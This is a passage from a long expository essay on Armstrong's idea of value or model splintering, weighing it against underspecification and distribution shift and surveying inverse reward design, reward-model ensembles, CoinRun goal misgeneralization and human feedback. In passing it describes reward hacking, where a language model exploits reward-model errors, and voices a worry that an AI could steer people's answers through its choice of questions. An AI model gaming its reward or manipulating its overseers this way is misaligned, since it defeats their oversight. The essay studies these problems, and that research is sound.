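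The framework has limits, some of which Plaut points out. It leaves out harm from interactions between agents that are each safe alone. It also can't easily distinguish an AI that tries to be safe and fails from one that doesn't try. And the classification is almost automatic, because no two situations are identical, so any failure that appears only after release follows some change of circumstances. Armstrong worried that he could fit nearly every safety problem into model splintering, and the same worry applies to distribution shift.

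### Underspecification and its relatives

The mathematics for the reduction comes from D'Amour and colleagues. A training procedure looks for a function f with low *risk*, which is its expected error on data from the training distribution:

risk(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here X is an input, Y is its correct label, and ℓ measures how far f's answer is from Y. Many functions may have a risk close to the minimum, and the procedure may return any of them. This setup describes value splintering if the labels are the developers' scores. The functions with risk close to the minimum are then the reward functions that match those scores, including R1 (happy people) and R2 (videos of happy people).

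Their simplest example is an epidemic. The number of infected people, I, changes according to

dI/dt = βIS/N − I/D

where N is the population, S is the number of people still susceptible, β is the transmission rate, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is about 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. The early case counts determine only that difference. If infections grow at a rate of 0.1 a day, for instance, the disease could have β = 1.1 and D = 1, or β = 0.15 and D = 20. The two curves look the same early on. But the first epidemic peaks with about 0.4 per cent of the population infected at once, and the second with about 30 per cent. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting program happened to start.

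The forecaster in this example has the correct theory of epidemics, and the disease follows one unchanging law, but transmission and duration could not be estimated separately from the early data. Armstrong similarly describes happiness as a bundle of things that occur together at first but later stop doing so. Epidemiologists separate transmission from duration by using outside information, such as studies of patients to estimate D and studies of people's contacts to estimate β.

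Genetics has a more literal kind of bundle, because many genetic variants usually occur together. A program that predicts a trait can therefore use one variant in a cluster to stand for the rest. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure that used different variants. All of them did about equally well on British people, but their performance varied far more on people the study classed as non-British. A predictor's score on the first group was a very poor guide to its score on the second (rank correlation 0.135).

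The statistician Leo Breiman had already named part of this the *Rashomon effect*, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, describes it as many models being equally accurate but processing the data in substantially different ways. Breiman warned that if rival models fit equally well, nobody should treat one model's explanation of the data as the truth.

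Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, studied a stricter condition, *predictive multiplicity*, in which models with nearly the same accuracy make conflicting predictions about cases in the training data. They measured it on a well-known dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. A model only 1 per cent less accurate than the best one gave different predictions from the best one for over 17 per cent of people, and for 44 per cent the prediction depended on the choice of competing model.

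Predictive multiplicity matches value splintering less well than the other two ideas do. Marx and colleagues proved that replacing the best model with a competitor can change at most a fraction 2e + ε of the predictions, where e is the best model's error rate and ε is the extra error allowed to the competitor. In the rube factory, "count red things" and "count cubes" are both perfect on the training objects, so e and ε are zero and no prediction on those objects can change. The two rules differ only on objects outside the training set. If half of those objects are red, half are cubes, and colour is independent of shape, the rules classify about half of them differently.

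| Idea | Where the candidates match | Where they differ | Does red versus cube fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rashomon effect | Accuracy | How they process the data | Yes |
| Predictive multiplicity | Accuracy, or nearly | Predictions on training cases | No |
| Underspecification | Accuracy on data like the training data | Behaviour on other data | Yes |
| Value splintering | Scores where the old model applied | Scores under the new model | Yes |

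Later writers treat the established ideas as parts of one subject. *A 6 or a 9?* (2025) calls underspecification closely tied to the Rashomon effect. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) reviews both alongside predictive multiplicity and *shortcut learning*, in which a model relies on an easy cue instead of the intended one. It also cites work from 1982 and 1992 on a method that keeps every hypothesis that fits the data and collects labels where those hypotheses disagree. So the practice of keeping several interpretations until something distinguishes them is much older than the term "splintering".

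A reader commenting on the post in which Armstrong and Gorman published their four definitions asked how model splintering differs from underspecification, the Rashomon effect and predictive multiplicity. The reader asked whether the only difference was the alignment setting, or whether "splintering" meant that the features inside a model fail to generalize. If it meant the latter, the reader wanted to know how a whole model could fail if its features did not. This is the only comment on the post, and nobody answered it there.

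Footnotes in the post give the critics some support. Armstrong and Gorman write that one could equally say the concepts stay the same and only the correlation between them breaks down. They add that most descriptive labels stand for collections of correlated features, so concepts break down when correlations do. Correlations that hold in training and fail elsewhere are the standard subject of robustness research. Adding new features to a model is the part of Armstrong's scheme with no obvious counterpart in that research, since D'Amour and colleagues define underspecification for a fixed set of inputs and a fixed class of functions.

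### What the proponents grant

Early in his 2020 post, Armstrong says that one could connect all the issues it raises to out-of-distribution behaviour, and he asks what an AI should do if it finds itself strongly out of distribution. After setting out the formalism, he rephrases the question as what the AI should do if refinements of its model splinter its reward function. If the two questions are the same, the formalism makes a known problem more precise but doesn't identify a new one.

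Rohin Shah, in a summary for the Alignment Newsletter, described splintering as one way of looking more formally at the out-of-distribution problem, by examining which model an AI had before and which model it moves to. The summary uses the example of honour, which people once valued as a single thing. The concept has since split into several more specific ideas, and it isn't clear how a reward for honour should apply to them. Shah welcomed the work because he thought ambiguity out of distribution was fundamental to alignment, so one can treat splintering as ordinary out-of-distribution generalization without thinking it less important. Koen Holtman thought the link was weak, because a classifier can encounter unfamiliar pictures without changing its model.

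Armstrong's continuum from a repainted car to a new ontology, which he described to Filan in 2022, also supports the critics' case, because it describes everyday and exotic cases in the same way. In *CoinRun*, a 2023 paper from his company, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues more explicitly call goal misgeneralization a particular form of out-of-distribution failure in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. Suppose R is the intended reward and R′ is some other reward. By their definition, an agent misgeneralizes if it behaves like a maximizer of both R and R′ in the training environments, but only like a maximizer of R′ in the new ones. This is underspecification followed by a shift, except that the definition concerns behaviour rather than predictions.

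Armstrong and colleagues also explain the failure in the critics' terms, saying that the AI selects the simplest goal that fits the training data because the data don't determine the intended one. They call their concept extrapolation algorithm a strong candidate to beat benchmarks for out-of-distribution generalization. This doesn't prove that the two problems are identical, since a special case can have features that the general case lacks. But anyone who argues that value splintering is a distinct problem has to name such a feature, and existing research already covers ambiguity, broken correlations and the preference for simple functions.

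### The blockchain objection

One candidate for such a feature is the large number of ways in which a goal can be extended. Filan pressed Armstrong on this in the 2022 AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, keeps growing, so nearly every day it reaches a length that appeared in no earlier example. Any concept can therefore be extended so that it carries on as before, or so that it reverses when the chain reaches some new length.

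Filan illustrated this with his bank balance. Everything he has done so far fits the goal of having a high balance equally as well as the goal of having a high balance until the blockchain contains, say, 800,000 blocks, and a low balance afterwards. He wondered whether this amounted to an impossibility result. A new feature of the world might be irrelevant, like the length of the blockchain, or it might matter enormously, as it would if something had switched off everyone's consciousness. What in the AI would let it distinguish the two cases?

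Armstrong first suggested combining the candidate goals conservatively. An AI could give each goal diminishing returns, for example by summing the logarithms of its scores on each, so that it never neglects any completely. This works for goals that only compete for resources. Armstrong pointed out that making paperclips combines easily with human flourishing, because a world can have more of both. He agreed that it works badly for strictly opposed goals, and Filan's two goals are exact opposites once the chain passes 800,000 blocks.

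He then argued that an AI should ignore such reversals unless it has evidence for them, as scientists do. He was thinking of "grue", a colour philosophers invented to discuss induction. In one version, a thing is grue if it is green until a certain date and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined before that date fits "emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "emeralds are green", yet nobody expects emeralds to turn blue. Armstrong said that if Filan were going to want a low balance, there would be signs of it, such as a plan to cash out on a particular date. But Filan was asking how a programmer would get an AI to reason this way, and had never claimed that anyone's values depend on the blockchain.

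Armstrong proposed scoring each extension on several criteria, including simplicity, agreement with people's meta-preferences, and not reversing at random. Filan asked what "at random" would mean. Armstrong answered that averaging over the extensions, with more weight on simpler ones, would remove most of the strange ones. For each extension in which a value reverses, there is another in which it doubles in strength, and there is no reason to favour either, so they tend to cancel out.

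Filan replied with an example in which averaging makes the AI indifferent to human happiness. If someone places a value of X on human happiness today, its value tomorrow could be X under one extension and −X under another, which average to 0. Armstrong responded that if a person has valued human life at about the same level for many days, then suddenly not valuing it and suddenly valuing it twice as much are equally valid departures from that level. Those are the departures that cancel, since 0 and 2X average to X.

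Both averages are correct, but they have different centres. The values 0 and 2X average to X, while X and −X average to zero. Cancelling a complete reversal around X would take an extension in which the value triples, since −X and 3X average to X. But arranging the extensions symmetrically around X already assumes that values usually stay as they are, and averaging was supposed to supply that assumption.

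Filan asked how a model would contain this symmetry without someone declaring it, and Armstrong said the difficulty seemed "exactly analogous to the problem of induction". Filan replied that induction can use a *prior*, the probabilities a reasoner assigns before seeing the evidence, so perhaps the AI needs a prior over concepts. Armstrong named complexity and meta-preferences as two sources for such a prior.

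Complexity helps because a rule that reverses must include the point at which it reverses. Writing the number 800,000 takes 20 binary digits, so under a prior that halves a rule's probability for each extra digit, the reversing rule gets about a millionth of the weight of the plain one. Armstrong said he didn't want to rely on this too much. One reason for caution is that an AI with a basic feature for "chain longer than 800,000 blocks" could encode the reversal in few digits. He preferred a stronger version, which compares each value with all of a person's other values. None of the others reverses when the blockchain grows, so it would be surprising if that one did.

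Meta-preferences would be another kind of evidence. If asked whether they would like their values to reverse once the blockchain gets longer, people would tend to say no. Armstrong acknowledged that an AI can't infer people's values from observations of them without some assumptions about how the two are connected. When he described the unwanted behaviour as values inverting "for no reason", Filan objected that there was a reason, which was that the blockchain got longer. A rule against reversals without a reason is therefore circular, because it helps only an AI that already knows what people count as a reason.

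The prior doesn't have to be very precise. If the extensions that reverse the value to −X have a combined weight of w and all the others leave it at X, the average is (1 − 2w)X, which has the right sign whenever w is below one half. Any prior that treats persistence as more likely than reversal is therefore enough to protect Filan's bank balance. The hard cases are those, unlike the blockchain, in which people themselves can't easily say whether a new feature matters.

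Armstrong would count such a prior as part of value extrapolation. He told Filan that programmers often build their values into technical rules without realizing it. For example, a filter might treat any article in the form of a list as likely clickbait. That rule mentions only format, but it contains a judgement about what is good for people, because clickbait means material that attracts people's attention when that isn't good for them. Similarly, he was willing to write a ban on random reversals into an AI by hand if it did well in tests.

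The blockchain objection therefore shows only that an AI needs a good prior, as every learner does. An image classifier could just as well call an animal a wolf until block 800,000 and a fox afterwards, and nobody concludes that image recognition needs a new field. Bad priors about values do come to light differently. If a geologist expected emeralds to turn blue, the next emerald would correct the mistake. But an AI that expects Filan to want a low balance can watch the chain grow for years without seeing anything that contradicts it. Only evidence about people can correct it, and the AI needs assumptions to interpret that evidence. A good prior is therefore more important for values than for emeralds, but the need is of the same kind.

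### How anyone would know it was solved

If value extrapolation were a separate problem, one might expect it to have its own test of success. A commenter on the post announcing Aligned AI asked Armstrong for such a test. The commenter suggested that a training method might solve the problem if the AI it produces, given the inputs it will actually receive, acts in ways that lead to good outcomes by human standards. But the commenter noted that this was basically an existing definition of an aligned AI, and asked how Armstrong's would differ. Armstrong replied that knowing whether a method had solved the problem would require understanding the algorithm's inner workings and proving theorems about it, because behaviour alone would not be enough evidence. When the commenter asked what those inner workings should look like, Armstrong gave a comparison to the moon landing and six conditions, which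 ranged from full tests in simple settings to examining the AI with interpretability tools.

The commenter found only the theory of extreme situations new, and doubted that anyone could build it, because value extrapolation seemed about as hard as machine generalization in general. The commenter also thought that a system's behaviour across a large class of cases may be too complicated for anyone to form confident beliefs about it, but admitted to having no concrete argument for this. Armstrong replied that he wanted much more rigour, but that results were also needed urgently.

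All six conditions would still make sense if "out-of-distribution generalization" replaced "value extrapolation." This gives the critics only a little support, because the conditions are so general that an engineer would ask for almost the same things before opening a bridge. Better evidence is that Armstrong, when asked which properties he wanted inside the AI, named none that were specific to values.

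### The state of the larger problem

Value splintering can be a case of out-of-distribution generalization and still be hard, because the general problem is unsolved. But researchers in that area have taken up much of what Armstrong said was neglected. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), an alignment position paper, makes underspecification central to its argument. Networks with equally low training error may solve a task in qualitatively different ways and generalize differently, so the paper recommends studying the structure a network has learned as well as its scores. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) examines what selects among equally accurate models of financial data, and treats the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, as an implicit prior. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* works out the smallest test that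 can decide between two candidate models. All three papers address versions of Armstrong's questions about goals without relying on the idea of splintering.

Experiments show how persistent the problem was in 2025 and how far ordinary methods could reduce it. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about images. It used 124 examples with misleading cues, such as a person who carries ski poles but is walking. No model got more than 37.9 per cent right, which is below the 40.7 per cent expected from random guessing, although the models scored between 64 and 85 per cent on ordinary examples. The comparison with guessing is somewhat unfair, because the examples came from questions that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had already answered wrongly. On newly generated pictures with the same cues, the best model reached 51 per cent. All 15 models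 are now old, so the scores don't show how well current models would do.

Further training produced a result more useful to the critics. Yang and colleagues trained a small model on generated pictures containing some of the cues, then tested it on cues it had not trained on. Its accuracy rose from 35.2 to 78.4 per cent, so a model can learn to resist misleading cues in general without being given a theory of how concepts extend. However, its performance elsewhere fell by 14 per cent. The training also used pictures whose correct answers contradicted the cue. An AI whose goal has splintered has no such examples for that goal, though other tasks might have taught it to resist misleading cues.

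The argument also depends on what critics mean by "out of distribution". In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal distinguish four kinds of data that researchers call by this name, and warn that people may think they have made progress on all four when it holds only in limited cases. The pictures of ski poles put familiar objects in misleading combinations, which is close to the repainted-car end of Armstrong's continuum. Getting them right does not show that a model could keep a goal about people intact after revising its idea of what a person is.

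## The case that human feedback can resolve the ambiguity

A reader of Armstrong's 2020 post compared splintering to two familiar feelings. People tend to feel surprised and confused when their picture of the world has to change, and torn when two things they want conflict. Anyone would want a human assistant in either state to act conservatively and ask for help, and the reader thought AI systems should do the same. On this view, an AI only needs to detect that its goal has become ambiguous, then ask someone what they meant or hold back until it finds out, which it can do without a theory of how to extend the concept of happiness.

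Some readers thought Armstrong was proposing to resolve the ambiguity by asking humans. One commenter on the announcement of Aligned AI could find only one way his recent research might lead to near-term products. The company might train several models on the same data, treat disagreement among them as a sign that the situation is unfamiliar, and then perhaps ask a human. The commenter thought this was promising. Koen Holtman remarked that the machine-learning literature was already full of uncertainty measures, and of remedies such as asking the supervisor, slowing down, or staying out of the uncertain region. If these readers are right, methods for dealing with value splintering already exist, whether or not it is a separate phenomenon.

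Holtman added that nobody should expect such measures to catch every bad situation. Armstrong replied that he was thinking more about how an AI could handle these situations automatically, and that detection would be a matter of degree.

### Disagreement as a warning

An *ensemble* is a group of models trained for the same task from different random starting points or on different samples of the data. In the rube factory, one member might learn to count red things and another to count cubes. They agree on every object from training but disagree about a blue cube, so the system asks the supervisor about blue cubes. Researchers have chosen questions this way for decades, and *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* lists several later uses of disagreement, including predicting how many errors a model will make on test data.

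An ensemble can also separate two kinds of uncertainty that a single model mixes together. Suppose a model gives a 50 per cent chance that people will prefer one summary of an article to another. The summaries may be equally good, with people evenly split between them, in which case the model would learn little from one more answer. Or the model may lack the information to predict which one people prefer. The first explanation is more likely if every member of the ensemble gives 50 per cent, and the second is more likely if half give 95 per cent and half give 5 per cent.

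In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested whether this works for goals learned from people. They studied *reward models*, networks trained on people's choices between pairs of texts to predict which text people would prefer. Developers then train a language model to produce text that the reward model scores highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Gleave and Irving made an ensemble of reward models by copying one language model several times, giving each copy a new random final layer, and training each on a different random half of the comparisons. They then used the ensemble to select up to 4,096 comparisons of summaries for labeling, each time picking the most informative of 16 candidates.

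Picking examples by ensemble disagreement did no better than picking them at random. To find out why, the researchers trained another ensemble on labels from an artificial judge whose exact preferences they knew, so they could measure the ensemble's error on every example. The rank correlation between disagreement and error never rose above 0.36. The researchers suspected that the ensemble's members were too similar because they had all started from the same language model.

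More varied ensembles do better, but they also have limits. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) compared ensembles of reward models that shared their initial training with ensembles whose members went through it separately. The separately trained ensembles generalized better, and both kinds beat a single model. Neither eliminated *reward hacking*, in which a language model earns high scores by exploiting errors in the reward model, because some errors were common to every member. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews this research and reaches the same conclusion. Shared errors are the worst case for a system that relies on asking people for feedback, because the members agree and nothing prompts the system to ask.

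### The stated goal as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a pot of gold quickly and to stay off the grass where it can. She writes a reward function that works well on her test map of grass and dirt. Then the robot meets lava. Alice never thought of lava, so her function has no penalty for it, and a robot that follows the function literally drives straight in.

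The remedy is to treat what Alice wrote as evidence about what she wanted. Let φ(ξ) be a list of the features of a route ξ, such as how many squares of grass it crosses. A reward function is a list of weights w, and a route's reward is wᵀφ(ξ), which means each feature times its weight, added up. Alice wrote the weights w̃, but her true weights are w*. The method assumes that she was likely to write weights that produce good behaviour, by her true standards, on the training map M̃:

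P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w*ᵀφ(ξ)])

The average E is over the routes a robot would take on the training map if it followed w̃. The number β measures how good a designer Alice is. At β = 0 her choice of weights is random, and as β grows she almost always picks the best available. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate for her true weights:

P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w*, M̃) · P(w*)

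No route on the training map crosses lava, so the lava feature is always zero and its weight has no effect on any route's reward. A true weight of −10 explains Alice's choice exactly as well as a weight of 0 or +10. Her function therefore gives the robot no evidence about lava, and the robot's beliefs about lava stay the same as in its prior, P(w*). The robot does learn about grass, because different weights on grass would have led to different routes.

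The robot still needs a rule for acting on these beliefs. If −10, 0 and +10 are equally likely, the average is zero, and a robot that maximizes average reward will drive into the lava just as before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot score each route by the least favourable weights it considers possible. Lava then counts as −10 and the robot goes around. They acknowledge that this robot would also avoid an unfamiliar object that happened to be wonderful.

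One of their tests is very close to value splintering. The robot has two sensors that both identify the terrain correctly on the training map. On the new map, one sensor identifies some squares as the target and the other identifies them as grass. Alice's reward function used only one of the sensors, but a function that used the other would have worked equally well in training, so the robot treats both as possible. It goes to a target that both sensors identify. An AI in the rube factory that followed the same rule would make red cubes whenever it could.

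Holding back also needs a definition. A worst-case rule compares outcomes with some reference point, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the choice of reference made a substantial difference. If the reference is the starting position, a very uncertain robot stays where it is. Comparing routes with typical ones from the training map worked best in their tests, though they expected the right choice to depend on the situation. A robot can safely stay still on a lawn, but not halfway through an operation. A reader raised a related worry with Armstrong in 2022, asking how long an AI should wait to learn more when it could always be missing some human value.

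### Choosing the most useful question

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that using their method well would depend on asking the designer follow-up questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives a way to choose those questions. In its example, Alice is training a program to book flights. She wants a low price, but would pay 5 dollars extra to avoid a layover and 3 dollars extra to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward function until the program picks the best flight on her screen, a 7-dollar nonstop. She forgets to penalize overnight flights because the program never wrongly picked one, and the next time it books one.

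Inverse reward design alone can't fix this, because it learns only that the 7-dollar flight was best. So the program has Alice choose between two reward functions, one that would pick a 6-dollar overnight flight and one that would pick an 8-dollar daytime flight. Neither flight is the one she wants, but her choice of the 8-dollar flight shows that she dislikes overnight travel, which her preference for the 7-dollar flight could not have shown.

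The program picks the question with the largest *expected information gain*:

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | r*)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and r* is the true reward function, which describes what Alice wants. The first term is the uncertainty in the program's prediction of Alice's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if r* were known, because Alice may answer carelessly or find the options hard to compare. Subtracting the second term keeps the program from asking questions whose answers are mostly noise.

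Suppose the AI in the rube factory thinks "count red things" and "count cubes" are equally likely to be the right rule. Asking the supervisor whether to count a red cube gives no information, because the answer is yes under both rules. Asking about a blue cube gives 1 bit if the supervisor never makes mistakes, about 0.53 bits if the supervisor is right 90 per cent of the time, and none if the supervisor answers at random.

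Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on choices among 100 flights with 20 features each, and on a navigation task, with a million possible reward functions. After up to 20 questions, the program that chose its questions this way did substantially better in new situations than one that asked at random, and often recovered the true reward completely. However, the test favoured the method, because the answers came from simulated people who made exactly the kind of errors the program assumed.

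### Is asking only a stopgap?

In the AXRP interview, Armstrong said a common misunderstanding of his approach is that it relies on human feedback. His company used feedback with AIs much less capable than people, but he said it was "ultimately not going to work". One way to avoid relying on it would be to generalize an idealized form of people's feedback, which he regards as another case of extrapolation.

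He gave little argument there for why asking must fail, but a sceptical reader of the company's question-and-answer session supplied one. In the reader's example, people train an AI only in an empty room with a chessboard, and teach it very well which rooms with chessboards they prefer. Then the AI leaves the room. Even if it notices that everything has changed and alerts the people, they can't review all the data it is collecting, don't understand the concepts it is forming, and probably believe their training covered everything important. Armstrong answered that an AI that is aware of how fragile human values are will be much more cautious. Caution might reduce the harm the AI does, but it doesn't help people understand the question.

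Someone can be less capable than the party asking a question and still be able to answer it. A patient can tell a surgeon which outcome she would prefer without knowing any surgery, provided the surgeon describes the outcomes honestly and in words she understands. But the more capable party writes the description, so Armstrong's worry that an AI could determine people's answers by its choice of questions applies here. That worry is more about honesty and explanation than about concepts that stop fitting together.

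Researchers have imitated the gap in ability by having a small model supervise a larger one. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models on correct preference labels, used them to label more data, and trained models several times larger on those labels. They tested the large models on the same dataset and on others that covered the same broad quality, such as harmlessness, but used different prompts and labelling rules. One large model beat its teacher by 1.48 percentage points on the original dataset but by only 0.52 on another. In some cases the large model did worse than its teacher on the new data.

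Le and colleagues reduced the problem by penalizing the large model when its internal representations drifted too far from those it had before this training. In one comparison, the penalty raised the large model's advantage over its teacher on new data from 0.60 to 4.41 points. But even with the penalty, a model trained on one helpfulness dataset scored 2.61 points below its teacher on another. These results support Armstrong's expectation that supervision by a weaker party carries over poorly to new situations, but they also support his critics, because the penalty that partly fixed the problem is an ordinary technique for distribution shift.

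### Nobody can choose an option that isn't there

Armstrong's more interesting reply is that getting the right extension of a goal among an AI's candidates is harder than choosing it from them. He told Filan that most machine learning produces a single candidate and that ensembles produce a few more. Bayesian methods produce a huge number, but he called this "a bit of a cheat" because someone has to specify them all in advance through the prior. Once good candidates exist, choosing among them can take very little feedback. Aligned AI settled the goal of one game-playing agent with a single bit.

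Inverse reward design fits his description. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that the method can't perform well unless the prior gives some probability to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. If the robot perceives terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, there is probably no way to weight those three numbers that captures what Alice wants, so no amount of inference will find one.

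They also tested robots without a lava detector, which received 50 numbers describing each square. When Alice's reward was a weighted sum of those numbers, robots using the method still mostly avoided lava, because some of the candidate sums penalized it. The robots did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no label for lava and sometimes labelled it as target, so any candidate reward function based only on the labels scored that lava the same as a real target.

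An experiment with *CoinRun*, a simple video game, shows the same failure in a system that can ask for help. During training, the coin is always at the far right of the level, so the agent learns to run right and usually runs past the coin when it is somewhere else. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let such an agent request moves from an expert whenever it was uncertain. They tested five measures of uncertainty on 1,000 levels. All five helped, but asking at random moments worked significantly better. When it relied on uncertainty, the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin. It rarely asked when it came to a coin in the middle of a level, even though the coin's position was the only thing that had changed since training.

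To find out how much better the agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two helper programs on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. The helper given the game screen asked 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper given only the agent's internal representation of the screen asked 6.1 per cent of the time with the coin present and 13.4 per cent without it. It had learned to ask near ledges instead. The agent's representation probably doesn't include the coin, because running right always earned the reward in training, so the agent didn't need to track the coin.

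This is good evidence for Armstrong's reply, because if an agent has no concept of a coin, no uncertainty measure that relies on its internal state can detect that it might have been supposed to collect coins. It is weaker evidence that value splintering is a separate problem, because Trinh and colleagues describe the failure as one of representation under distribution shift. They suggest training agents whose representations keep more than the reward requires.

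### When the answers are wrong

Human feedback can still fail because people can be misled or unsure, especially in unfamiliar situations. Armstrong told Filan that feedback is reliable exactly when it points towards what people really value, which an AI could easily check if it already knew those values. Elsewhere he distinguished preferences that people have but haven't expressed in enough detail from preferences that are undefined. More feedback helps with the first kind but not the second, because there is no defined preference to reveal.

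People also give misleading answers in familiar situations. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 human comparisons of article summaries and ended up with a model that just copied the first sentences of each article. The labellers knew what a good summary was, but the project's researchers thought that time pressure had led them to favour copied sentences, which were quick to check for accuracy.

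Asking more people corrects random mistakes but makes shared ones worse. If 101 people each independently have a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If a common bias lowers each person's chance to 40 per cent, the majority is wrong about 98 per cent of the time. The parameter β in inverse reward design accounts for designers' random mistakes but not for consistent bias. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues named this as a limitation and hoped to test better models of error on real people.

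This objection also applies to value extrapolation, because an AI that extends people's values starts from their examples and judgements. If the labellers reward copying, an algorithm that extends their preferences perfectly will extend a preference for copying, unless it has other evidence that they would disapprove.

### Asking in advance

An AI might not know when to ask, so people could try to answer the hard questions before it faces them. A commenter on the announcement of Aligned AI proposed collecting data directly on how human preferences extend to extreme situations and to very capable AIs. OpenAI had greatly improved its language models by having people rank outputs by how well they followed instructions, and the commenter thought developers could build a similar dataset about systems much stronger than current ones.

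The CoinRun results are somewhat encouraging. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. This modest variety in training was enough, and the agent never had to generate rival goals or ask anyone. But the experimenters knew to vary the coin's position. With human values, the commenter's dataset would help most in situations that someone had already thought of, and its usefulness in other situations would depend on how well reward models generalize.

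Recent benchmarks measure this on fairly ordinary requests. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, about 70 per cent of them previously unreleased questions that people had put to chatbots. For each prompt, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. The best model scored 84.1 per cent overall, with 96.7 on safety but only 66.3 on following precise instructions. Models that led the previous version of the benchmark scored at least 20 points lower on this one.

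Unfamiliar prompts account for only part of that drop, because the older test offered two responses and the newer one offers four. A model that judges each comparison correctly 90 per cent of the time, independently, will pick the best of four responses only 73 per cent of the time.

A harder test is whether reward models can adjust to what a particular person wants. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, generated four responses to each request in different styles, then rewrote the request four times so that a different response became the right one each time. In one set, about the meaning of "armed robbery", a terse, formal response suits someone who wants a precise legal definition, and a chatty one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. The best of 24 reward models picked the right response 49.27 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. The model that did best in two-way comparisons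 got 69.97 per cent of them right, less than the 78.4 per cent it had scored on *RewardBench 2*, where it had to choose among four responses. The requests concerned style and stated fairly clearly what the person wanted, so the results are discouraging for anyone who hopes that a reward model will extend people's preferences to situations nobody has described.

Using a reward model also pushes it towards inputs that its training didn't cover. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the *reward-model generalization gap* as the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on its training data and on the outputs of a system trained to maximize its scores. If people tended to prefer longer answers in the training data, the reward model may learn that length is good. The language model then produces increasingly long answers, eventually far longer than any that people rated.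 Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data could give very different scores to outputs produced by this kind of training. So the ambiguity can grow because the system is pursuing its learned goal, even if nothing changes in the outside world.

### Written principles

Developers can also write down general principles and train AI systems to follow them, which requires fewer individual human judgements. A principle such as "do not mislead the user" covers cases that no labeller has seen, but only as far as its words have a clear meaning in those cases, and the concepts those words express can also splinter.

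*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) measured how clear one such document is. Three AI models from different companies judged whether 5,000 responses complied with OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet judged 48.1 per cent of the responses non-compliant, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 per cent, and OpenAI's o3 35.5 per cent. Claude and o3 agreed on 67.5 per cent of responses. If they had made their judgements at random at those rates, they would have agreed on about 51 per cent. Most of the disagreements came from different readings of the principles rather than carelessness. In one case, the judges disagreed about whether a response that deliberately leaves out relevant information is still factual.

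Someone therefore still has to decide what the principles mean in hard cases, although the principles reduce the number of questions people have to answer. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that written specifications often contain contradictions and gaps, which leaves human annotators and training algorithms with a lot of discretion over which principle takes priority.

The same review reports that very different responses from several models to the same scenario strongly predict a fault in the specification there. This favours the advocates of asking, because disagreement can show where people need to make a decision, even though it failed to do so among Gleave and Irving's near-identical reward models.

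## The case that more capable AI will handle it anyway

People would not have to settle an ambiguous goal if the AI could work out for itself what they meant. When Aligned AI announced that its method could get an agent in CoinRun to go for the coin, a commenter replied that a capable enough AI would need no special method. In the commenter's view, AI becomes extremely dangerous at about the point where it can reliably do science, technology, engineering and mathematics, because it can then improve itself. But doing science requires noticing when familiar concepts stop working, thinking of alternatives, and running experiments to choose between them. An AI that could do this would see a coin in the middle of a level and recognize that reaching the coin and reaching the far right both fitted everything it had learned. It would treat the two goals as about equally likely, then try each one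 or ask a person, and keep updating until it was reasonably sure.

The commenter concluded that splintering poses little danger, because an AI that can handle it is unlikely to go badly wrong and one that can't is too poor a scientist to do the worst kinds of harm. The commenter allowed for exceptions, such as an AI with superhuman powers of persuasion or one that people put in charge of weapons.

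One of the two suggested experiments, trying each goal, would have failed in this case. Aligned AI's agent received no reward in the new levels, so it could not have learned which goal was right by trying them and would have had to ask someone.

### A scientist's caution

The commenter had already made the argument at length in *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches skilled people at most tasks. The commenter accepts that models splinter, and treats coping with this as a large part of science. In principle, chemistry follows from quantum physics, but the calculations are far too big, so chemists use simpler models that hold within limits. Biologists, psychologists and economists use coarser models still. A researcher or an AI that couldn't tell when a model was leaving its range of validity would keep making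 false predictions.

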